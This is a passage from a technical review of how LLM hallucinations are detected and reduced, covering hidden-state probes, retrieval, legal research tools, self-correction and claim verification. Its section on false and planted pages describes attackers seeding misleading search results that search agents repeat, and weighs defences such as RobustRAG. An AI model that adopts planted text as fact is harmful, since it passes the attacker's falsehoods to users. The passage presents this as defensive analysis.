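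The RAGTruth result may also be partly noise. The paper holds back a fifth of each dataset for testing, which for RAGTruth is 100 answers. With so few, a detector that guesses will score anywhere from about 0.38 to 0.62, so a weak but real signal could easily go unnoticed. (The confidence intervals for HaluBench are about half as wide as 100 answers would allow, so the real test sets may have been larger.)

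### Is RAGTruth really unsolved?

Two other studies got much better results on RAGTruth. The observer probes by Rathmayr and colleagues scored 0.88 on its human-labelled answers. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets and had each model write its own answers, which GPT-4o-mini then labelled. Some of their AUROCs on RAGTruth's prompts were:

| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
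|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| MIND, trained on labels | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| SelfCheckGPT with NLI | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

Token log-probability, which needs no training and almost no extra computation, came within 0.08 of SAPLMA on every model.

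The amount of training data could explain part of the disagreement. Rathmayr and colleagues trained on about 15,000 answers and reduced each hidden state to 512 numbers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu had at most 400 training answers, and DRIFT must learn a weight for each of 49,164 numbers. But a few hundred examples have been enough on other datasets, so the amount of training data is unlikely to be the only cause.

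The same name can also refer to different detectors. MIND was designed to learn without truth labels. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained it that way, on labels guessed from entropy, and it scored 0.51 on RAGTruth. Li and colleagues trained it on truth labels instead. Farquhar and colleagues reported 0.79 for semantic entropy on their datasets. Li and colleagues computed it from five samples instead of ten, with a different entailment model, and it averaged only about 0.60 over all their datasets.

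None of the 544 AUROCs in *OpenHalDet*'s main results is below 0.50, although many are within a few points of it. A detector that guesses at random should get an AUROC below 0.50 about half the time. The most likely explanation is that the code reverses a detector's scores when they rank correct answers as more likely to be hallucinated, which a product can't do without labels. AUROCs in the low 0.50s are therefore very little evidence that a detector works, while those above 0.70 are less affected.

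### Simple probes do as well as complex ones

Despite their disagreements, these studies give the same answer about design. If an engineer has labels, an elaborate probe is rarely worth the trouble.

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, looked for the reason. They gave three models with about 7 billion parameters true and false answers from three datasets and saved the hidden state h at the last token of each answer. They then computed the difference between the two averages:

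δ = average h of false answers − average h of true answers

Ranking answers only by how far their hidden states lie along this direction, δ · h, gave an AUROC of 0.834. A classifier trained on the hidden states with this direction removed scored 0.499, no better than guessing.

Hidden states vary for many reasons unrelated to truth, so a classifier can do better than δ · h by giving less weight to directions where that unrelated variation is large. However, it has to estimate the variation in about 4,000 dimensions from limited data. Linear discriminant analysis with shrinkage, which is designed for such estimates, reached 0.920. Logistic regression scored 0.928, and 0.952 with a penalty that keeps its weights small, which matched or beat twelve more elaborate designs. Averaging the probes from the five best layers added only 0.002.

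However, the 0.952 comes from ready-made answers, and two of the three datasets are TruthfulQA and the dialogue part of HaluEval. Lee and colleagues limit their conclusions to this set-up. Answer length can't explain the result, since length alone scored no more than 0.61 in their check, but other differences in wording could still contribute. The set-up clearly makes a large difference, because SAPLMA, which has almost the same design as their probe, scored 0.54 on the HaluEval questions in *PARALLAX*.

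*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 kinds of input to a probe on five models and seven datasets, using answers that the tested models wrote themselves. The hidden state averaged over tokens and layers scored 0.83, the last token's hidden state scored 0.82, and the hidden states of every layer joined into one vector scored 0.81. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised the scores of weak inputs but hardly changed those of strong ones. Most of the benefit of training came from the first 128 to 256 labelled answers, which a small team could label in a few days.

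In the tests by Li and colleagues, the detectors with the highest averages across all the datasets were SAPLMA (0.73 to 0.78, depending on the model) and the label-trained MIND (0.74 to 0.76), both small neural networks that read hidden states. ICR Probe also learns from labels but has a much more intricate design, which tracks how attention and hidden states change from layer to layer. It averaged about 0.60, as did HaloScope, which was designed to learn from unlabelled answers.

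A simple probe trained on a model's own answers should therefore reach an AUROC of roughly 0.75 to 0.85 on similar questions, and lower on some tasks. For one-sentence news summaries, no detector that Li and colleagues tested exceeded 0.70.

### Probes on unfamiliar questions

Those figures assume that the training and test questions come from the same dataset. Srey and colleagues also trained probes for Qwen-3-8B on one dataset and tested them on others. Some of the other datasets had the same format (short answers, yes-or-no questions or multiple choice), and some had a different one:

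| What the probe reads | New dataset, same format | New dataset, different format |
|---|---|---|
| Last token's hidden state | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Average hidden state | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Share of attention on the prompt | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Internal variance | 0.76 | 0.75 |

Changing the topic did little harm to the detectors here, but changing the format removed most of their signal. Internal variance was the exception. It consists of three numbers, two for how much the hidden states differ between layers and one for the entropy of the token probabilities. A probe with only three inputs can't learn much that is specific to one dataset. Internal variance still isn't a safe default, because the ranking of the inputs changed with Gemma, and the two layer measures, used alone, sometimes reversed direction between datasets.

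Hallucinations are even harder to detect in long text. Srey and colleagues trained a probe on 256 claims from short biographies written by Qwen. The probe scored 0.78 on similar claims but averaged only 0.62 on eight other sets, most of them about subjects such as cities, films and artworks. The entropy of the token probabilities, which requires no training, averaged 0.68 on those eight sets.

One explanation is that a probe learns a direction specific to its training dataset. Lee and colleagues found that the direction δ from one dataset was roughly at right angles to the direction from another, so learning one should not help a probe detect the other. A detector can even do worse than guessing on a new dataset. In *PARALLAX*, DRIFT scored 0.31 on HaluBench after training on RAGTruth, which means that it rated the true answer as riskier in 69% of pairs, so software that relied on it would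 tend to withhold true answers.

Some probes do transfer, such as those by Obeso and colleagues. These were trained on long answers on several subjects, and this variety may have helped more than any detail of the design. It would be worth testing this by training the same simple probe once on a narrow dataset and once on a broad one of the same size.

### Faulty labels

Test scores also depend on the labels, which software usually assigns. ROUGE, an old method that needs very little compute, counts the words that an answer shares with the reference. If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris", all of the reference's words appear in the answer, but only one of the answer's six words appears in the reference. The combined score is 2 × (1 × 1/6) / (1 + 1/6), or 0.29. This is below the usual cut-off of 0.5, so the program marks the correct answer as a hallucination.

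This can inflate a detector's score as well as lower it. Suppose the detector adds up the negative log-probabilities of the tokens, a sum that grows with every extra token. Long answers then get high risk scores. ROUGE also wrongly marks many of them as false, so the detector is credited with finding errors that don't exist. According to Srey and colleagues, Santilli and colleagues showed in 2025 that a shared length bias of this kind distorts the ranking of detectors. They also cite Janiak and colleagues, who found in the same year that ROUGE agrees poorly with human judgements and can seriously mislead researchers about how well detectors work.

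Srey and colleagues compared automatic labels with a person's on 100 answers from each of three datasets:

| Labelling method | TriviaQA | SciQ | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L (longest shared word sequence) | 85% | 55% | 95% |
| Judge model (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) | 98% | 94% | 97% |

On SciQ, a set of science questions, ROUGE was barely more reliable than chance. Probes trained on ROUGE labels did worse than probes trained on the judge's labels when both were scored against the judge's labels, so bad training labels lowered the scores in this experiment.

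Judge models can fail too, and their rate of agreement with people may not show it. About 89% of the claims from Qwen's descriptions of books were true, so a judge that always answered "true" would be right 89% of the time but useless for testing a detector. Gemini marked every claim as true on the sample of book claims that a person checked, so Srey and colleagues switched to GPT-5.4 Mini for long text. Checking the judge's detection rate as well as its agreement with people catches this failure.

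### When false answers are rare

Even an accurate AUROC can mislead readers about how a detector will perform, because it doesn't depend on the share of answers that are false. That share is half in HaluBench, as *PARALLAX* uses it, but may be a few percent in a good product.

A detector that catches 80% of false answers and wrongly flags 20% of true ones has an AUROC of about 0.88, if the scores of true and false answers follow bell curves of equal width. The best probes on HaluBench average the same AUROC. If 5% of 10,000 answers are false, this detector flags 400 of the 500 false answers and 1,900 of the 9,500 true ones, so only 17% of its 2,300 flags are correct.

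In general, if p is the share of false answers, c the share of those that the detector catches, and w the share of true answers that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are right = p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × w)

With the same detector and different shares of false answers, 10,000 answers give:

| False answers | Correct flags | False alarms | Flags that are right | Errors among unflagged answers |
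|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 80% | 20% |
| 20% | 1,600 | 1,600 | 50% | 5.9% |
| 5% | 400 | 1,900 | 17% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 80 | 1,980 | 4% | 0.3% |

As with judge models, the rarer the errors, the less likely a flag is to be right. A stricter threshold helps somewhat. If the detector flags only 2% of true answers, and the scores follow the assumed bell curves, it catches about 36% of the false ones. For 10,000 answers, 5% of them false, that means roughly 180 correct flags and 190 false alarms. About half the flags are then right, but the detector misses 320 errors instead of the 100 it misses at the looser threshold.

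Deleting all 2,300 flagged answers would remove nearly five true answers for every false one. A person reviewing them instead would find an error in about one in six, compared with one in twenty without the detector. With an AUROC of 0.75, which is closer to the average for simple probes in *OpenHalDet*, the detector would correctly flag only about 270 answers for the same 1,900 false alarms, and the reviewer would find an error in one in eight flagged answers.

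## How much does retrieval reduce hallucination?

Retrieval can prevent some false answers, while detectors only flag them. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches the web or a document collection before the model answers and adds the passages it finds to the prompt, so the model can copy a fact such as a date instead of recalling it. When the model hasn't learned the facts and the documents contain them, retrieval can cut the share of wrong answers from over 50% to 2 or 3%. When the model has learned most of the answers or the search results are poor, the gain can be close to zero, and on some questions accuracy falls.

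A typical retrieval system splits the documents into passages and uses a small model to turn each passage into a vector. It turns the question into a vector in the same way, then puts the five or ten passages with the most similar vectors in the prompt. This requires only text access to the main model, but it adds a search step and makes the prompt longer.

Huang divides retrieval into three decisions: what evidence to look for, which source to trust, and which of the available passages the model uses. A mistake in any of them can produce the same wrong answer.

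### Which step failed?

Huang suggests three changes to the prompt that tell these failures apart:

| Change | Result | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Add a passage that a person has verified | The answer becomes correct | The search missed the passage, or the model didn't open it |
| Replace the true passage with a plausible false one | A correct answer becomes wrong | The model follows documents even when its memory is right |
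| Move the passage within the prompt | The answer changes | The model overlooks text in some positions |

If the answer stays wrong even with the verified passage, better search won't help, and the engineer should look at the model or the instructions.

Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, ran the first test on 50 outdated claims about sport. Google's Gemma 4 31B endorsed 14 of the claims when it had to find the right Wikipedia page among ten search results, and none when the software put the same page in the prompt. It had not opened any page in those 14 cases. The much smaller Qwen3-8B gave the outdated answer in 16 of 49 cases when it had to find the page, and still did so in 8 of 49 when the page was in the prompt.

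For the second and third tests, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, changed one statement in a true passage so that it supported a particular wrong answer. They counted only questions that each model had answered correctly without documents. On trivia questions, GPT-5.6 switched to the false answer in 8 to 21% of cases, depending mainly on its instructions. On average, the fifteen models were misled most often when the false statement was near the end of the text and least often when it was in the middle, but its position barely affected GPT-5.6's rate.

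### One search or several?

The simplest method searches once, using the user's question as the query. This works if the question names the thing to look up. Some questions don't, such as "In what year was the actor who plays Dave in *Alvin and the Chipmunks* born?" A single search may return many pages about the film and none with a birth year. An iterative method breaks the question up:

1. It searches for the actor who plays Dave and finds Jason Lee.
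2. It searches for Jason Lee's year of birth and finds 1970.

Suppose the model fills in the first step from memory. In *Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024), a model asked to write down what it remembered about this role named Zachary Levi, who plays a different character in the sequel. The second search would then look up Levi and return his birth year, 1980. If the user next asked what the actor did before films, the software would search for Levi again and miss Lee's years as a professional skateboarder. Both answers would be wrong, even though each would match its retrieved page and every page could be accurate.

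Software can guard against this by using an intermediate name in the next query only if a retrieved passage supports it. Asking the model to check its own steps is a weaker safeguard. *SoK* (2026), a review of agents that search repeatedly, points out that such checks depend on the same fallible model.

A third approach searches only when the model seems uncertain. The model drafts its next sentence, and if some tokens have low probability, the software searches for the sentence's content and has the model rewrite the sentence. This reduces the number of searches, but it requires token probabilities, and the software won't search if the model is sure that Levi plays Dave, even if that is wrong.

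More searches don't guarantee better answers. *FreshLLMs* (Vu et al., 2023) compared Self-Ask, which splits a question into smaller ones and searches for each, with its own method, FreshPrompt, which searches once but puts more results in the prompt. With GPT-4, Self-Ask answered 56% of multi-step questions correctly and FreshPrompt answered 67%. The two methods gave the model different evidence, so this result doesn't show that splitting questions is useless. A fair test would give both methods the same documents and count the searches.

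### Accuracy with and without search

FreshPrompt lists each search result's source, date, title, snippet and highlighted words in a standard format. It sorts the results from oldest to newest, keeps ten, and adds five worked examples. In April 2023, Vu and colleagues tested it on 500 questions, half about facts that change over time and a quarter based on a false premise. Under strict grading, which fails an answer for any false or outdated detail, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 28.6% to 75.6%.

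This gain of 47 percentage points does not equal the drop in hallucination, because the grading gave no credit for declining to answer, and GPT-4 without search had declined 60% of the questions about fast-changing facts. Accuracy rose from 61.4% with one search result to 77.6% with fifteen. The order of the results mattered less. When the prompt contained only snippets, sorting them by date gave accuracy about 2 points higher than shuffling them.

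*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested newer models on 1,000 short factual questions, asking each question three times. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.4 answered 28.6% correctly from memory and about 55% wrongly. With OpenAI's document search, the same model got 94.8% right and about 2% wrong. Products using Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had error rates of 2 to 3%.

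This is close to the best case for retrieval, because the researchers had collected one document for each question, and 982 of the 1,000 documents contained the answer. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the tested products, though OpenAI's product scored highest on their main measure.

The gains vary a great deal between tests:

| Test | Model | Questions | Documents | Gain in accuracy |
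|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do Rosario and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Short factual questions | 1,000 files, nearly all with an answer | 66 points |
| Vu and colleagues | GPT-4 | Many about changing facts | Google results | 47 points |
| Walters and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna and six open-weight set-ups | Claims about facts that changed after training | Ten search results, always including the right page | 27 to 42 points |
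| Wang and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Trivia, medicine and obscure subjects | Google results | 1 point |

The last result averages gains and losses. Search raised Claude's accuracy by about 8 points on medical questions and 6 points on obscure subjects. On TriviaQA, where the model got 82% right without search, search lowered accuracy by 5 points. About 70% of the retrieved passages did not directly contain the answer. These are 2024 models, and newer ones may be better at ignoring poor results. A team should still test its system with and without retrieval to see which questions retrieval helps.

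Longer answers leave more room for error, and on *HalluHard* web search only roughly halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate.

### Search results that the model doesn't open

Current assistants often choose which pages to open. Walters and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. It ran one search, received 18 results and opened none of them. It answered yes, citing PayPal's own site, although Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier. With its standard web search, Luna opened no pages in 54% of the cases in which it searched.

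Across the seven set-ups in the controlled test, 6.4% of answers based only on snippets were outdated, compared with 1.3% of answers that cited a page the model had opened. Some of this gap may come from weaker models opening fewer pages. But the test with the Wikipedia page in the prompt suggests that reading the page helps, so it makes sense for software to fetch the top few pages automatically when a question is about something that changes, such as who holds a job.

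Another simple fix is to repeat the user's full request after each page the model opens, because a long page can separate the request from the answer. On a task where models had to find the one outdated line in a fact sheet, this corrected 41 of 157 failures.

Models with search still invent links. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 4.8% of the web addresses cited by eight models with search were fabricated. For two "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write long reports, the combined rate was 10.7%, with 13.3% for one agent and 3.5% for the other. Software can prevent most of this by logging the addresses the search tool returns and rejecting any cited address that isn't in the log.

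### Commercial legal research tools

Legal publishers had advertised retrieval as a way to avoid hallucinations. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three products in spring 2024 with 202 preregistered questions. They graded the answers by hand and counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported something.

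Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on just over one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on one in three. GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated on 43% of questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026).

Part of this improvement came from giving fewer complete answers. Westlaw gave incomplete answers to 25% of the questions and Ask Practical Law to 62%. Among complete answers, the hallucination rates are about 21% for Lexis, 44% for Westlaw and nearly half for Ask Practical Law. Magesh and colleagues found that direct answers from Westlaw and Ask Practical Law were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

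The products show which documents they retrieved, so the researchers could often work out what had gone wrong. The causes correspond roughly to the three steps, and one hallucination can have several:

| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply to the question | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model reasoned wrongly from its sources | 28% | 61% | 49% |

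Better search would probably have helped Lexis most, while Westlaw's model often had a relevant case but misread it, for example by presenting one party's argument as the court's decision. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", Lexis relied on a source defining "moral turpitude", a similar-sounding but unrelated term. It also applied an abortion standard that the Supreme Court had overturned in 2022. An overturned decision reads much like a valid one, so a search based on similar wording can't separate them. The index needs to record each decision's court, date and current status so software can filter out those that don't apply.

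The questions were deliberately difficult, and the products have changed since 2024, so these rates don't describe current legal tools. They are still good evidence that connecting a model to a trusted library isn't enough to prevent hallucinations.

### When memory and documents disagree

In tests by Wang and colleagues, Claude's answers with and without retrieval conflicted on about 19% of questions. Its memory was right in 47.4% of these conflicts and the retrieved passages in 52.6%, so always following the passages would have been only slightly better than choosing between the two at random.

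Astute RAG tries to choose case by case. In its simplest version, it makes two calls to the model:

1. The model writes a short passage from memory, or says that it doesn't know.
2. The software adds this passage to the retrieved ones and labels each as "own memory" or "external retrieval". The model groups passages that agree, drops irrelevant ones, proposes an answer for each group with a confidence score, and picks the best-supported answer.

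Claude's accuracy was 61.7% with this method, compared with 55.5% for ordinary retrieval and 54.5% for memory alone. When memory and retrieval conflicted, it picked the right answer about 80% of the time.

The source labels seem to contribute little. When Wang and colleagues removed them in a test with Gemini 1.5 Pro, the results were:

| Dataset | Without labels | With labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
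| Natural Questions (real Google searches) | 48.1% | 50.2% | +2.1 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 82.3% | 81.6% | −0.7 |
| BioASQ (medicine) | 57.7% | 58.0% | +0.3 |
| PopQA (obscure subjects) | 39.9% | 40.5% | +0.6 |
| All questions | 58.6% | 59.2% | +0.6 |

A difference of 0.6 points on 1,042 questions is about six answers and could easily be due to chance. Most of the benefit came from simpler parts of the method. Ordinary retrieval scored 53.7% with Gemini. Adding the passage from memory and filtering out irrelevant text raised this to 57.9%, and the full method added another 1.3 points.

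Instructions have a larger effect than labels. Zhou and colleagues either told models to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken (the strict prompt) or let models rely on their own knowledge (the soft prompt). When given a false passage, GPT-5.6 gave up a correct answer about 20% of the time under the strict prompt and 8% under the soft one. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were about 16% and 6%. With true passages, average accuracy on these trivia questions was nearly the same under both prompts, so the strict prompt had no clear benefit.

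This may not hold for private documents. A model can't have learned a company's current refund policy from public text, so its memory is no protection against a false passage and may itself supply a wrong answer. A strict prompt makes more sense there, as it does when the user asks what a document says, not what is true. (Context-aware decoding pushes a model towards the documents by changing token scores, and it carries the same risk when the documents are wrong.)

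### Passages that don't settle the question

Search often returns pages about the right subject that don't contain the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls retrieved text sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite, plausible answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend. In 93% of 115 hand-labelled cases, Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example in its prompt, correctly judged whether the text was sufficient.

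Adding retrieved text made models less likely to decline to answer. The share of questions declined fell from 84% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 100% to 19% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some of this drop is expected, since the text answered many of the questions. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the text was insufficient, including to some questions they would have declined without it.

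Before the model answers, a program can check whether the retrieved text is sufficient to answer the question. If it isn't, Google Research's *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* recommends retrieving more text or reordering the results. The leading models still answered 35 to 62% of questions with insufficient text correctly, sometimes by combining a partial clue with what they had learned in training, so declining all such questions would lose correct answers. Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to decide when to answer. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised the share of answers that were correct by up to 10 percentage points, but there was no gain for Gemma 27B on one set of multi-step questions.

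Do Rosario and colleagues tested whether products would decline to answer the 18 questions whose answers were missing from their documents. Over three attempts at each question, CustomGPT.ai's product answered 17% of the time, OpenAI's 22% and Google's 98%, although OpenAI's and Google's were prompted to decline if the documents lacked the answer. Some of these answers were correct, drawn from what the models had learned in training. Google's product gave wrong answers in 20 of the 54 attempts and OpenAI's in 6.

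Questions with no answer in the documents were so rare in this test that they hardly affected the overall error rates. If they had made up 30% of the questions, and the products had behaved as they did here, the overall error rate would have been about 13% for Google's product and 5% for OpenAI's. These estimates are rough because they rest on only 18 questions, but they show why a team should include unanswerable questions in its own tests.

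### False and planted pages

A page that contains a false answer can still count as sufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition. Checking a draft against its sources won't catch the error either, because the draft matches the page. The system needs some other reason to doubt the page, such as its origin or a conflict with other evidence.

Walters and colleagues warn that a model may repeat an attacker's misleading text from a search snippet without opening the planted page. Models built for searching may be especially easy to mislead. In the trivia tests by Zhou and colleagues, four search agents trained by reinforcement learning replaced a correct answer with the planted one in 30 to 44% of cases, even when the prompt allowed them to use their own knowledge. The general-purpose commercial models averaged about 10%. The two groups differ in more than their training, so the search training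 may not be the cause of the difference.

One defence, RobustRAG, has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, so a planted page can influence only one answer. In tests by Wang and colleagues, where the web pages had ordinary errors but no attack, RobustRAG raised Claude's accuracy by 1 point over ordinary retrieval but lowered Gemini's by 8, partly because Gemini often declined to answer. It also needs more passages with the right answer than passages that agree on a wrong one. If only three of ten passages contain the right answer, three planted pages that give the same wrong answer can match them.

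Repetition is also weak evidence on the open web, because many pages copy the same article. Software can group near-identical passages and count each group once, though this won't catch an attacker who rewrites the text for every page. Restricting the search to a list of trusted sites gives stronger protection against planted pages, but it misses facts that appear only on other sites.

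## What do checks on a finished draft catch?

A model can have the right documents in its prompt and still add something they don't support. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites October 2026 results from Vectara's Hughes leaderboard. The latest models from four leading developers, including OpenAI and Google, hallucinated at rates between 6.5% and 19.2% when writing summaries. Software can catch some of these errors by checking the draft before the user sees it.

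How much a check catches depends largely on the new information it adds. A search result, a database record or an error message can expose a mistake that the model might well repeat if it only reread its own answer.

### Splitting the draft into claims

Most checks on long answers follow the design that *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes. A language model splits each sentence into claims, a search component looks for evidence on each one, and a verifier labels the claim "supported" or "not supported". The software then keeps, corrects or deletes the claim.

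Take this answer, adapted from a test example in Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*: "Justice Ashok Kumar Mathur headed India's 7th Central Pay Commission. The government created it in 2014. It submitted its report in 2016." The last date is wrong, and a single web page is enough to check all three sentences:

| Claim | What the page says | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Mathur headed the 7th Central Pay Commission | Its chair was Justice A. K. Mathur | Keep |
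| The government created the 7th Central Pay Commission in 2014 | The government appointed it in February 2014 | Keep |
| The 7th Central Pay Commission submitted its report in 2016 | It submitted its report on 19 November 2015 | Change 2016 to 2015 |

The splitter has to replace "it" with the commission's name, because a search for "It submitted its report in 2016" would find nothing useful. If no page gave the report's date, the software could delete the date and keep the rest of the sentence. (Conformal methods can set the threshold for such deletions so as to limit the error rate.)

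Splitting a draft into claims introduces errors. *ElementCheck* (2026) found that language models often cut sentences into pieces that are too small or that change the meaning. For example, a model might reduce "The commission raised pay only for new staff" to "The commission raised pay", and the verifier would then check a claim the draft never made. The prompt also affects the quality of the claims. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) avoided a well-known splitting prompt designed for biographies because, on general questions, it frequently produced claims that no outside source could confirm.

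The wording of a search can also bias the results towards the draft's claim. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a draft said that California produces the most peaches. A search for that sentence found an article that repeated the claim, while a search for "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article that named South Carolina.

### Can a model correct itself?

The simplest check is to have the model review its own draft. In Self-Refine, a 2023 method by Madaan and colleagues, the model criticizes the draft and rewrites it, several times if necessary. This requires access only to the model's text, but as Huang points out, the model still draws on the same memory in the second pass as in the first.

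Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, showed that asking a model to correct its own answers could make them worse. After two rounds of self-correction, GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Some earlier studies had reported gains, but they used the answer key to stop the model from revising answers that were already right.

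Self-Refine raised the score from 44 to 67 on a task of writing text that contains a given set of words, but the gain was due to an unclear first prompt. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirements more clearly in that prompt, a single call scored 81.8, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1.

Newer models are better at correcting their own answers, mainly where an answer is easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on logic puzzles in which a model can check a proposed solution one condition at a time. Self-correction removed about two thirds of the errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. On harder questions, the models sometimes spoiled as many answers as they corrected. On one set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected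 12.75% of its answers and spoiled 13.25%.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, comes closer to a test of factual knowledge. All five models gained between 1 and 7 points on its multiple-choice questions. But Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about three quarters of its initially correct answers, and its score rose only because it changed slightly more wrong answers to right ones. This looks more like guessing again than finding mistakes. A team that tries self-correction should count repairs and new errors separately, since a small net gain can hide many of both.

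### Chain-of-Verification

A model can sometimes answer a narrow question correctly after getting the same fact wrong in a long answer. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, built a four-step method on this:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. It writes questions that would test the draft's facts.
3. It answers each question in a separate prompt that doesn't contain the draft.
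4. It compares these answers with the draft and writes a corrected version.

In one example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, it answered Chicago, so the final version left her out.

Step 3 leaves the draft out of the prompt because a model tends to repeat its earlier mistakes when the prompt includes them. Dhuliawala and colleagues also found that open questions work better than yes-or-no questions, since the model tends to answer yes whether or not the fact in the question is correct.

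On biographies by Llama 65B, the share of facts that a checking program marked correct rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the average number of facts per biography fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 9.3 correct and 7.3 wrong facts before the check, and 8.8 correct and 3.5 wrong facts after it. The method removed about half the errors but few correct facts. It was less selective on lists like the one of politicians, where it cut the wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 per answer but also cut the right ones from 0.59 to 0.38, or by about a third.

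Llama 65B made far more errors than current models do, so the gain today may be much smaller. The method also can't help when the model has learned the wrong fact or never learned the right one. In the same test, a product that searched the web still did better on very rare facts.

### Revising a draft from evidence

RARR, the system by Gao and colleagues, searches after the model has written its draft. For the pay commission example it works like this:

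1. A language model writes questions about the draft, such as "When did the 7th Central Pay Commission submit its report?"
2. The software searches Google for each question, cuts the top five pages into passages of four sentences, and keeps the most relevant passage.
3. The model states what answer the draft implies and what answer the passage implies, and decides whether they agree.
4. If they disagree, the model picks out the words that need changing and rewrites them. The software rejects edits that change more than 50 characters or half the text.

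RARR's third step prevents needless edits. When Gao and colleagues removed it, RARR changed "ocean currents" to "ballast water" in a sentence about how a starfish had reached the Great Barrier Reef. The passage it had found said only that ballast water often spreads invasive species.

Human raters judged 150 revised answers to real Google searches. The share of sentences that the retrieved evidence fully supported rose 8.0 points, from 35.4% to 43.4%, and 90% of the revisions kept the draft's original intent. EFEC, an editor trained for this kind of correction, gained 12.9 points from the same evidence but kept the intent in only 16% of cases. It often increased the share of supported sentences by deleting content. For example, it reduced the pay commission answer to a statement that the commission was created in 2014, which is well supported but leaves out the chair and the report.

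RARR left more than half of the sentences without full support, partly because it tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence. It also made new mistakes, such as changing the network that had aired the series *In the Heat of the Night* from NBC, which was correct, to MeTV, a channel that shows repeats. In another case it corrected the number of fingers on Homer Simpson's hand but left a conclusion that depended on the old number.

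*Return or Revise?* (Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues, 2026) tested such edits on a much larger scale. Llama 3.1 8B answered 25,870 questions from memory, then revised each answer using five Wikipedia passages. Depending on the search method, revision corrected 18 to 26% of the wrong drafts and made 6 to 7% of the right ones wrong, raising overall accuracy from 47% to between 54% and 58%. In one case, the model correctly named Anne Boleyn as Henry VIII's second wife, then read a passage that confirmed this and switched to Anne of Cleves, whose name appeared further down.

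Better search produced more repairs but did not reduce the damage. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues also trained a model to predict when revision would help, which added 1.1 to 1.3 points over always revising. In another approach, the system wrote a fresh answer from the passages without seeing the draft, and a trained model chose between that answer and the draft. This beat choosing between the draft and a revision by about two points for Llama and four for another model, OLMo. A team that can search for every question may therefore do better to keep the draft out of the second prompt.

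### Entailment checkers and judge models

Many products use a checker as a guardrail, a program that blocks an answer or sends it back if a claim lacks support. The checker may be a small entailment model, a general judge model, or one of the "decision models" that several companies released in 2026. A decision model reads a text and a statement and returns the probability that the statement holds, without generating text.

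The main public test, LLM-AggreFact, has 29,320 claims from eleven datasets. Each claim has a source text and a human label. The test scores checkers by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they catch, so guessing scores 50%. Hobbs and Hinson report 79.5% for their system, GauntletScore, which combines the verdicts of three models. They sell it, but they have published its verdict on every claim so that others can verify the score. The best single model, nimble-v4-max, matches GauntletScore.

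Checkers with similar scores can make quite different mistakes, as a sample of 2,992 claims shows:

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| First decision model | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Second decision model | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| General frontier model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |

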